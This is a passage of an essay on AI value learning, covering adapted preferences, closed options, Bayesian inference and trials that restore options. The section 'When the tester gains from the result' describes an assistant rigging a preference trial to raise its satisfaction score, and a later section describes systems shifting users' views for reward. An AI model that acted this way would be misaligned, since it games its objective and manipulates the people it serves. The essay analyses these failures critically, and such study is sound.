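Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The cheaper pack was available to her, so a list of the shop's stock wouldn't correct the robot's mistake. A value learner needs to know what a person believes she can choose, as Colburn's account of adaptive preferences would also suggest.

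The researchers tested several kinds of mistake about a person's options in small simulated grids, where a robot had to learn how the person weighed reaching a goal against crossing lava and spending time. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. The researchers measured regret, the reward a robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true set. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot lost no reward in at least half the cases of each kind.

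A few errors produced very high regret. If the robot's set contained all of the person's routes and also a better one that she lacked, the average regret was 0.23. If the robot also did not know about some of the routes she did have, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. The extreme errors occur when a person chooses the least bad of several poor options and the robot's set leaves out the worse ones. Her choice then looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers that she wants what she was trying to avoid. The same error could arise with Vasanti, whose case Baber discusses. A system that assumed Vasanti could always return to her family, and had no record of the destitution she feared, would infer that she liked living with a husband who beat her.

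Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. In their simulations, assuming too large a set tended to do no harm, or even to help, as long as the person could choose her best option. That condition fails for anyone who has lost the option she most wanted, so the advice is least suitable for the people this test concerns. The researchers also drew most of the sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

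One of the two possible mistakes is easier to discover than the other. If the assistant's records wrongly list the bridge as closed and the woman walks across it, the error is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a system in this position fall back on a safe default. If the records wrongly list the bridge as open, she never crosses it, which looks the same as not wanting to.

### Inferring the constraints

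A system could try to infer from behaviour which options are closed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that pools the behaviour of many people with different preferences. The method alternates between grouping people with similar preferences and updating its estimate of what each group wants. It then marks as forbidden the unvisited places whose closure would best explain everyone's behaviour. For example, if most people in a town would benefit from using a bridge but none of them does, the bridge is probably closed.

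The method was designed for physical obstacles that block everybody, and it works for those, but many social constraints block only some people. When the town council bars women from the café on the square, men still go there. The café is therefore not on the list of places nobody visits, and the method would have to attribute the women's absence to their preferences. Analysing women separately would solve this, but only if someone already suspected that sex mattered. After the ban ended, the method could also make the opposite error and keep treating the café as closed to women if fear or gossip kept them all away.

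Inferring wants and constraints together is harder than inferring either alone. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), some existing methods of learning constraints must be given the reward people were pursuing, and others need people to label what they want separately from what they think unsafe. The study works with preferences that mix several unknown objectives. The constraints in this research are mostly safety rules that people choose to respect, so the results may not apply to options that people have lost. But the assistant faces a similar difficulty with the woman and her bridge. It could infer from her bus journeys that something had blocked her way if it knew that she loved walking, or that she liked the bus if it knew that the bridge was open.

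Natural experiments avoid much of this difficulty because someone has usually recorded the closure. The council publishes the repair dates, and Transport for London knew which stations had closed. A system with access to such records needs to infer only what the person wants.

### People who are still learning

The formula for choices assumes that a person knows what she likes and that her likes stay the same. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that she already acts on her preferences well. They consider a system that watches someone who chooses badly at first and then improves. In one version, her average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In another, her choices gradually come to follow the formula. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences in these settings,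 and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

This model would suit the London commuters, some of whom had been using a worse route before the strike. A system that treated their old routes as nearly optimal would have inferred that they liked something about those routes. But the model assumes that a person has one underlying reward function and gets better at pursuing it, so it doesn't describe the fox who comes to scorn the grapes without getting better at anything.

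Other researchers let preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for treating a user's current preferences as a fixed target. It describes Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDPs, a formal model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI system's actions can help change it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system that helps form someone's preferences also helps produce the evidence it learns from. Suppose the assistant infers in the third month of the repairs that the woman likes the bus, and fills her diary with early meetings she can reach on time only by bus. When the bridge reopens, it may not be a real option for her, and her continued bus journeys would then seem to confirm the inference.

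People's answers also change when their options stay the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked moral preferences over time and sorted participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to them. Some seemed to change because they came to consider fewer factors, while others changed in different ways. The study concludes that different causes of change call for different approaches to alignment. In the test, a person may therefore change their mind after an option reopens for reasons unrelated to the reopening. To find out how often that happens, a value learner would need to watch similar people whose options did not change.

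### Past choices and lasting differences

Economists faced a version of this problem when studying employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may have changed them, for example by eroding their skills, or they may be people who would often be out of work anyway. In 1981, James Heckman distinguished true state dependence, in which past choices or experiences change present ones, from lasting differences between people that can produce the same pattern.

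Lasting differences between people are hard to tell from the effects of past choices, as two invented towns illustrate. In Northtown, half the residents take the bus on 90 per cent of days and the other half on 10 per cent, whatever they did the day before. In Southtown everyone is alike, and each resident takes the bus with a chance of 82 per cent if she took it the day before and 18 per cent if she did not. In both towns, half the residents take the bus on any given day, and 82 per cent of yesterday's passengers ride again today. Records from two consecutive days therefore cannot distinguish the towns, although past journeys have no influence in Northtown.

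A third day of data helps tell the towns apart. Among people who took the bus on Monday but not on Tuesday, half take it on Wednesday in Northtown and only 18 per cent in Southtown. A closure helps even more, because it puts everyone on the bus regardless of their tastes. If both towns close their footbridges for a day, 50 per cent of Northtown takes the bus the next day, as always, and 82 per cent of Southtown does. This assumes that a forced journey affects people the same way as a chosen one.

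The closure shows that past journeys matter in Southtown, but habit and learning would both have that effect. Later behaviour can help to separate them. The share taking the bus falls from 82 per cent to 70 on the second day and 63 on the third, and eventually returns to 50, as we would expect if a habit were wearing off. If people had learned that the bus was better, the share should have stayed high.

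People who adapted to the closure should regain their old preference once the bridge reopens, whatever they did in the meantime. Journey records alone would not distinguish a town full of such people from Northtown, where the closure changed nobody's mind.

### Four explanations of one commuter

The assistant can make the same comparison for the woman whose bridge has reopened. Suppose it considers four explanations for her months on the bus and initially gives each a probability of 0.25.

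- Constraint only: she wanted to walk all along and took the bus because she had to.
- Adaptation: she came to think little of walking because she couldn't do it.
- Learning: she found out that she likes the bus better, perhaps because she can read on it.
- Habit: the bus became her routine, whether or not she learned anything.

Suppose also that the assistant uses the following invented chances of what she will do once the bridge reopens.

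| Explanation | Walks again at once | Walks again later | Never walks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adaptation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Habit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out in Bayes' rule, and the new probability of each explanation is the chance of the observation under that explanation divided by the sum of the chances under all four. If the woman walks on the first morning, the chances add up to 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 1.95. The probability of constraint only is then 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, and that of adaptation is 0.70/1.95 = 0.36.

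Suppose the assistant also knows that the woman said during the repairs that walking to work was a waste of time. The chance that she would say this is 0.1 under constraint only, 0.8 under adaptation, 0.9 under learning and 0.5 under habit. Multiplying these chances into the calculation gives the lower half of the next table.

| What the assistant observes | Constraint only | Adaptation | Learning | Habit |
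|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks at once | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Walks later | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Never walks | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Disparaged walking, walks at once | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Disparaged walking, walks later | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Disparaged walking, never walks | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

If the woman goes back to walking as soon as the bridge reopens, learning and habit are unlikely explanations, but adaptation and constraint remain hard to tell apart. Her immediate return is only 1.36 times as likely under constraint alone as under adaptation, whereas the remark is eight times as likely under adaptation as under constraint alone. If the council kept closing and reopening the bridge, and each return counted as independent evidence, it would take seven immediate returns to outweigh one such remark.

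The remark is no more decisive by itself. Before the bridge reopens, it leaves the probability of learning at 0.39 and of adaptation at 0.35, because someone who has learned that the bus is better will also speak badly of walking. The evidence for adaptation is strong only if the person disparages walking and then walks as soon as the bridge reopens.

The woman wants to walk tomorrow whether she had adapted to losing the bridge or had only put up with the bus, so the difference doesn't affect how the assistant plans her journey. It matters the next time she loses something and says she doesn't miss it. If she adapted to losing the bridge, the assistant has some reason to doubt her, but if she only put up with the bus, it has no evidence that closures affect what she says.

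The example favors the method in several ways. "Never" can only mean "not during the period the records cover". With only a week of records after the reopening, the assistant could not distinguish a late return from none, and if the woman were still taking the bus, it would assign a probability of 0.44 to learning and 0.39 to habit. The calculation also treats the remark and the return as independent once the explanation is known, but a woman who has made fun of walking might stay on the bus for a while to avoid looking foolish. The list of explanations is also incomplete, since she may have hurt her knee during the repairs, or the new bridge may be noisier than the old one.

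The chances themselves are the hardest part to justify. To estimate that 70 per cent of adapted people return at once, researchers would need a group they already knew had adapted, and another test to identify it. A system could instead look for groups with similar behaviour in a large set of records, but the records would not show which group had adapted and which was constrained.

### What three experiments identify

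Experiments that close or open options can supply some of these estimates. Larcom and colleagues compared the journeys of 18,113 commuters before and after a London Underground strike that closed stations for two days. Commuters who had departed from their usual journey during the strike were afterwards 5.7 percentage points less likely to make it than those who had not. Some of them may have departed from it for their own reasons and been more inclined to vary their route anyway. When the economists instead counted as affected only commuters whose usual first or last station had closed, the difference shrank to 0.9 points. That definition depends less on commuters' own decisions, but it misses people who had to change their route because a station in the middle was closed, so the economists consider the lower figure an underestimate.

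Those who had changed their journey during the strike also cut their travel time by about 20 seconds each way on average, compared with the others. Habit alone would not make the new routes quicker, so this supports the view that these commuters learned from the strike. The economists calculate that this saving, applied to each day's travel over four years, is worth about £380. Commuters who searched sensibly would have tried the alternative earlier unless a single trial cost them more than £380, which the economists find implausible. A value learner that assumed near-optimal choices would have misjudged some of these people before the strike.

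The strike identifies the average effect of a forced trial but provides little evidence about adaptation. Commuters had only two days to talk themselves out of wanting their usual route, and those who went straight back to it could have done so under either constraint or adaptation, as in the example.

Robert Jensen (2012), in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, studied an option that opened and stayed open. In rural districts 50 to 150 kilometres from Delhi, he chose 80 villages at random and sent in recruiters for call centres and other office services, a new industry few villagers knew about. The recruiters held an information session in each village once a year for three years and helped any woman who wanted a job. Another 80 villages received no recruiters. The table compares the two groups of villages after three years, for women who were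 15 to 21 at the start.

| Outcome | Villages without recruiters | Difference in villages with recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the new industry | 0.4% | +4.6 points |
| Works for pay away from home | 21% | +2.4 points |
| Has married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Has had a child | 43% | −5.7 points |
| Number of children wanted | 3.0 | −0.35 |

Jensen also asked women whether they expected to work for pay before marriage. In the villages with recruiters, 43 per cent expected to, against 30 per cent elsewhere. Far more women raised their expectations than found a job in the new industry, so knowing that the jobs existed may have mattered to women who never took one. But only 344 women answered this question, presumably those still single. Since the recruiters' visits had delayed some marriages, the single women in the two sets of villages may have differed somewhat.

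Because Jensen assigned the villages at random, the recruiters' visits almost certainly caused the average changes. It is less clear that anyone's earlier wishes were adaptive. A woman who doesn't expect to work where there are no jobs is forecasting accurately. A woman who wants three children without the prospect of a career, and two with it, may be weighing the same things under new conditions, which is how Baber would see it. The recruiters also provided information and practical help together, so the experiment cannot separate women who had not known about the jobs from those who had known but could not get them. Jensen notes that his data don't show who makes these decisions. If a woman's parents decide when she marries, a later wedding may reflect a change in what they want.

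The experiments by Sjåstad and his colleagues come closer to isolating adaptation, because the invented feedback changed only what people believed about their chances. According to Pedersen's notice, the researchers found the effect in the United States and Norway, in the laboratory, the field and online, and repeated it in two preregistered studies. A statistical analysis suggested that people were protecting themselves by denying that the test mattered to them.

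The experiments identify the very short-term effect of discouragement on predicted happiness. They suggest that a value learner should not take a person's low opinion of a goal at face value just after she has failed at it. They do not show how her opinion would develop over fifteen years without a piano, or whether she would choose differently.

### From a group to one person

Each of these experiments produces an average, but an assistant has to deal with one woman. Only about one in 20 affected commuters found a better route because of the strike, while the rest were merely delayed, and the data don't show which group any given commuter belongs to.

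Even among the affected commuters who switched routes, some would have switched without the strike. Suppose that 4 per cent of unaffected commuters changed their route during those weeks and 9.4 per cent of affected commuters did, a difference close to the one the economists found among the most regular travellers. Then about 40 of every 94 affected commuters who switched would have done so anyway, and an observer who attributed a randomly chosen switch to the strike would be right 57 per cent of the time. This assumes that the strike never discouraged anyone from switching. If it did, it must have caused more of the observed switches, because the difference of 5.4 points would be what remained after subtracting the people it discouraged.

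Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Jensen's villages, women wanted 0.35 fewer children on average. Among 100 women, this could mean that 35 wanted one fewer and 65 had not changed, or that 60 wanted one fewer and 25 wanted one more. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because no woman lived through the same three years both with and without the recruiters.

Sjåstad and his colleagues found that people with a strong motivation to achieve did not fit the average pattern. Even after poor feedback, they correctly predicted that a big improvement would bring them joy. If a value learner raised everyone's predictions to correct for sour grapes, it would make these people's predictions less accurate.

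An average can still give an assistant a better starting point than four equal probabilities. Suppose a study of similar closures had found that constraint explained 60 per cent of cases, habit 25 per cent, adaptation 10 per cent and learning 5 per cent. If the woman never went back to walking, the probability of habit would be 0.56 and that of learning 0.32, whereas equal starting probabilities gave 0.24 for habit and 0.67 for learning. Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the starting probabilities, which depend on the group the assistant compares her with. There is usually no single correct group. She is a commuter, a woman of a particular age, and someone whose employer has just moved the start of the day to half past eight, and studies of each group might suggest different starting probabilities.

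The importance of this distinction depends on how the system uses its answer. If the example's probabilities are right and 1,000 people never go back to walking, calling all of them learners would be correct for about 675 and wrong for 325. A bus company that only needs to know roughly how many passengers will stay can accept that error rate. But an assistant that stops mentioning the bridge to all of them would withhold it from 238 people who ride out of habit and 79 who have adapted, some of whom might be glad to hear of it. The assistant would do better to keep the probabilities and look for evidence about each person, by asking her or, more intrusively, by arranging for her to try the walk again.

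Individual records sometimes contain such evidence. Larcom and colleagues describe a commuter who always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf before the strike and tried starting from Elverson Road during it. Afterwards the commuter alternated between the two stations, apparently comparing them, and then settled on the new one. Someone who had merely fallen into a new habit would have had little reason to go back and compare, and someone who had only put up with the detour would have returned to Sydenham for good. If the woman walked across the bridge a few times in the first fortnight, took the bus on the other days and then kept to the bus, the assistant would have much better grounds for concluding that she had learned something than any group average could provide.

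## Restoring an option on purpose

The council reopened the footbridge for its own reasons, and the assistant only had to watch. Most lost options don't come back on their own. For example, a man who cooked every day might move into sheltered housing where the flats have no cookers, and after two years of delivered meals call cooking a waste of an afternoon. No outside event is likely to show whether he talked himself out of cooking or found that he would rather have the time. But the assistant that orders his meals could book the shared kitchen in the building next door for him and see whether he uses it.

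### Five steps

1. Consent. The assistant tells the resident that it can book the kitchen, why it is offering, and what it will record. If he refuses, it books nothing and does not raise the matter again for an agreed time.
2. A trial period. He has the kitchen for twelve weeks, with any help he needs to get back into practice.
3. A guaranteed way back. His delivered meals stay available at the same price, and he can return to them on any day without giving a reason.
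4. Repeated observation. The assistant records what he eats each week, starting well before the offer and continuing for some months after the trial.
5. A rule fixed in advance. For example, if he cooks on at least three days a week in the last month, his preference for delivered meals has vanished. If he cooks less than once a week, it has survived. Anything in between counts as no result, and so does an early end to the trial.

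The assistant could get cleaner data by quietly cancelling his meals for a fortnight, but that would take away something he relies on. Some people object even to gentler steering. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

Asking for consent also affects the answer. *Constructive Alignment* treats every attempt to find out what people want as an intervention. It cites experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were identical. The resident may likewise respond differently to "Do you miss cooking?" and "Would you give up your meals?" Someone should settle the wording before the trial begins.

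The records from before the offer show how much his habits normally vary. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests giving some answers more weight than others when a preference has legitimately changed, and using methods that resist noise when answers only fluctuate. If the resident has always skipped meals at random, one good week in the kitchen is weak evidence of what he prefers.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents the assistant from stopping when the result suits it. Suppose the resident doesn't care whether he cooks and decides each week by tossing a coin. After twelve weeks, the chance that cooking is ahead by at least two weeks is 39 per cent. If the assistant instead stops as soon as cooking is two weeks ahead at any point during those twelve weeks, the chance rises to 58 per cent.

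The end date can spoil the trial too. If the resident expects to lose the kitchen after twelve weeks, he may not bother to buy good knives or relearn old recipes. He should know from the start that he can keep the kitchen if he wants it.

### Reopening without a verdict

Offering the kitchen may be worth doing even if the assistant would learn nothing from the result. The resident can take up cooking again if his preference was adaptive, or decline and carry on as before if he learned that he would rather not cook, and nobody has to work out which is the case.

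This argument assumes that adapted people take an option when it comes back. The man who avoids the baths doesn't go when they reopen, because he is sure he would hate swimming. Reopening them helps him only if someone also persuades him to try them, and persuasion is a stronger intervention than the argument allows for.

The argument also assumes that declining an option has no drawbacks. The philosopher David Velleman disagrees in *Against the Right to Die*, arguing that a right to euthanasia can harm patients even if they choose wisely whether to use it. A blog post on his argument, *Making Suicide an Option* (2009), gives the milder example of a dinner invitation. Someone may most want to spend the evening at home, but once a friend invites her, she can only do so by turning the friend down. *'Alive by default'* (2019) describes a similar burden on patients, who may have to justify going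 on living if they want others to think them reasonable.

The resident has much less at stake, but if his daughter hears about the kitchen, he may have to explain every week why he isn't using it. Likewise, if a firm lets its staff work from home when they are ill, someone who stays in bed with flu may have to explain why they aren't working.

An option can also do good before anyone uses it. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* answers Velleman with the case of Maynard, a woman with untreatable brain cancer, who wrote that having the choice gave her "a sense of peace". Whether an offer feels like a burden or a relief seems to depend on the person and on who else is watching. *Too many choices?* (2010) reports a meta-analysis of 50 experiments by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, who found that consumers generally respond well to having many choices. But shoppers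 don't have to justify turning down a product to people who favor it.

Some options are better left closed because the person closed them herself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her fast food anyway. An assistant that reopened options whenever it could would undo her precaution. Reopening the betting shop has the same effect on the man who had started walking with his daughter. Before reopening an option, a value learner should find out who closed it and why.

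Hope can also be harmful, as it may have been for the Michigan patients waiting for a reversal. A resident who has made peace with delivered meals might lose that peace if he hears that he may get a kitchen, and he would feel worse if the booking then fell through. The assistant should therefore confirm the booking before mentioning the kitchen to him.

A rough calculation shows how much these downsides matter. Suppose that a resident who has adapted gains 10 points from cooking again, and that anyone who declines the offer loses 1 point. If every adapted person accepts, the offer is worth making when the chance that the resident has adapted is above 9 per cent. If only half of them accept, the threshold is 18 per cent. If people who decline lose 4 points, because the offer unsettles them, the thresholds rise to 29 and 57 per cent. So the assistant needs some idea of how common adaptation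 is among people like the resident, but it doesn't need to decide whether he has adapted.

### Measuring options instead of wants

Some researchers try to build the policy of keeping options open into a system's objective, so that the system doesn't have to infer what people want. They use "empowerment", which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) defines as the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and her future states. This measures how much her actions can affect what happens next. If two people are locked in separate rooms and only one has a key to hers, she has more empowerment, even if she never leaves.

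*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes text. The assistant writes only the text that another language model can predict with high confidence, such as routine code, then stops so that the person can make the decisions that matter. The assistant doesn't assume what the person is trying to build.

This suits the resident, whose stated wants are in doubt. But a betting shop also widens what a gambler can do. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that we should ask which range of options is best for a person, not just whether the range is adequate, and we can't determine that from mutual information. Mutual information also misses social drawbacks unless the designers add them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) partly addresses this by basing its measure of a person's power on a model of human behaviour, which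 can include what she expects others to do. Such a measure could in principle rate a café where the neighbours gossip below one where they don't.

Other people's options matter too. If the resident books the kitchen every afternoon, his neighbours can't use it then. Much earlier work considered one assistant and one user, or treated bystanders as adversaries. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* counts a fall in someone's empowerment as a loss of agency.

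### When the tester gains from the result

If the designers score the assistant on how satisfied the resident is, the assistant is arranging a test that helps determine its own score. For simplicity, assume the resident ends up either content with delivered meals, which earns the assistant 9 points a week, or wanting to cook, which earns it 4 points a week because the kitchen is often busy.

The assistant can schedule the trial for quiet afternoons and order the ingredients he likes, or it can schedule it for nine in the evening, when he will find the sink full, and either would count as a trial.

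| Trial | Chance he ends up wanting to cook | Chance he ends up content with meals | Average weekly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoons | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0 |
| Late evenings | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 |

The late bookings score much higher, and never mentioning the kitchen scores higher still, at 9 points a week. If the assistant learns by trial and error which arrangements raise its score, it will drift towards bad kitchens, even if no one programs it to mislead him. The rule fixed in advance won't help, since it will correctly record that he stopped cooking.

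Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed this problem for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking earns 10 points and medicine 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

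The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost it an extra point whichever career followed, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without asking, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which it would have learned by asking. An assistant that is half sure the resident likes his meals has the same reason to leave the kitchen unbooked.

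Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent cannot affect, such as the instruction someone would have left in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that about the instruction in the envelope. Applied literally, this would remove the resident's trial, since nobody else was going to book the kitchen. It would also make the verdict depend on a distant hypothetical, which risks the conditional fallacy. In the simulations, however, the right answer was whatever the mother would say under a fixed policy of going to her. The equivalent here is a trial whose hours, equipment and wording the assistant can't alter, and whose result someone else reads.

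This protection is incomplete. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and the resident's rights to refuse, pause or leave let him do that. An assistant that gains from his leaving could make the first week unpleasant. Counting an early exit as no result prevents a false conclusion, but he still ends up without the kitchen. Taking away his right to leave would be worse, so the designers should also stop scoring the assistant on his satisfaction during and after a trial.

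Carroll and colleagues extend the problem to people whose preferences change. In their example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which loses the system 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and every later showing earns 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because clickbait pleases people immediately but erodes their trust later. A short kitchen trial could mislead in the same way if the novelty hasn't worn off.

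They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find fault with all of them. Scoring by the initial preferences can lock those in. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one and would reconvert him if he stopped believing. Scoring by the final preferences, as the option-restoration test tends to do, lets the system shape them freely. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person could come to have. Offering the kitchen passes if a contented resident loses nothing by the offer, which was the doubtful premise of the argument for reopening. Doing nothing always passes, so this standard may often recommend it.

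Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence on Bob can seem welcome if his story is told differently. Suppose the system shows him music he dislikes at first and then comes to love. The mathematics could be identical, so it can't be what makes the original conversion objectionable.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If the structure of the problem doesn't determine which changes are acceptable, whether they are acceptable must depend on how they happen. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement is a reason not to simply accept the resident's present view. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* similarly argues that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from experiences that would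 have changed those values.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes constraints on how a system may change someone. One limits the conflict it may create between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. A badly run trial with the resident could satisfy both. He would eat his meals, feel no conflict and look back without regret, because he never found out what a good afternoon in the kitchen was like. Looking back can catch changes that people come to resent, but not changes that leave them content.

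Evidence from existing chatbots suggests that people's approval is a poor safeguard as well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got more approval than average. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer also sometimes favoured such replies, although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

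These are only signs of potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. But some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted.

An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) points the other way. Participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one without knowing which. They rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task, and the researchers honoured that choice for some of them. If anything, participants liked the flattering version less, though the differences were small. But they were working on set tasks, which may matter because the worrying conversations in the Claude data were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health. A test of whether someone still wants an option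 she lost is likely to be personal, so the more reassuring result is a poor guide to it.

### Options that cannot come back, or cannot be undone

Some losses can't be undone, like the pianist's fifteen years without practice. The assistant can then look at the nearest substitute, such as a digital keyboard and a patient teacher, or at people who lost the same thing and regained it. Often, though, it should leave the matter alone. Concluding that her contempt for the piano was adaptive would not help her decide how to spend the evening, and raising the subject might make her less content. The conclusion could still matter to others, such as a landlord deciding whether to keep banning instruments.

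Other restored options can't be tried and then undone. Suppose the law sealed an adopted man's birth records, and he has long said he doesn't want to know who his parents were. If a new law opens the file, he can leave it unread for as long as he likes, but reading it would be irreversible. Even learning that the file is open is irreversible, because from then on not looking is his choice. The assistant could ask him well before any law changes, in general terms, what kinds of news he wants to hear. If he does become curious, he could start with his parents' medical history, without their names, or talk to people who have read their own files, though neither would show for certain how he would feel after reading his.

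### Three policies

A value learner that can't clearly tell whether a present preference is adapted or learned can defer to it, discount it, or stay uncertain and keep the option open. To compare these responses, suppose there are 100 residents like the one with the kitchen. As before, an adapted resident gains 10 points from cooking again, a resident who declines an offer loses 1, and half of the adapted residents accept. Suppose also that a resident who truly prefers the meals loses 6 points if they are replaced.

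| Policy | What the assistant does | Total if 30 have adapted | Total if 60 have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | Orders meals and never mentions the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Discount | Replaces everyone's meals with cooking | −120 | +360 |
| Keep open | Offers the kitchen to everyone | +65 | +230 |

Discounting does the most harm where adaptation is rare. Where adaptation is common, discounting scores best on these figures, which can tempt a planner to overrule people for their own good. But the assistant could improve the offer instead. If lessons and company raised acceptance among people with adapted preferences from half to four fifths, keeping the option open would score 428 in the last column, more than overruling everyone, and the 40 people who like their meals would keep them.

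Deferring is the better policy when a person closed the option herself, as Alice did, when trying it can't be undone, or when its loss doesn't matter to her. Sharma and colleagues mention people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and an assistant doesn't need to offer them the old method. Anyone who has lived for a while has lost thousands of such options, so an assistant that raised them all would be a nuisance. It has to guess which ones the person might still want, and its guess will depend partly on the stated preferences it has reason to doubt.
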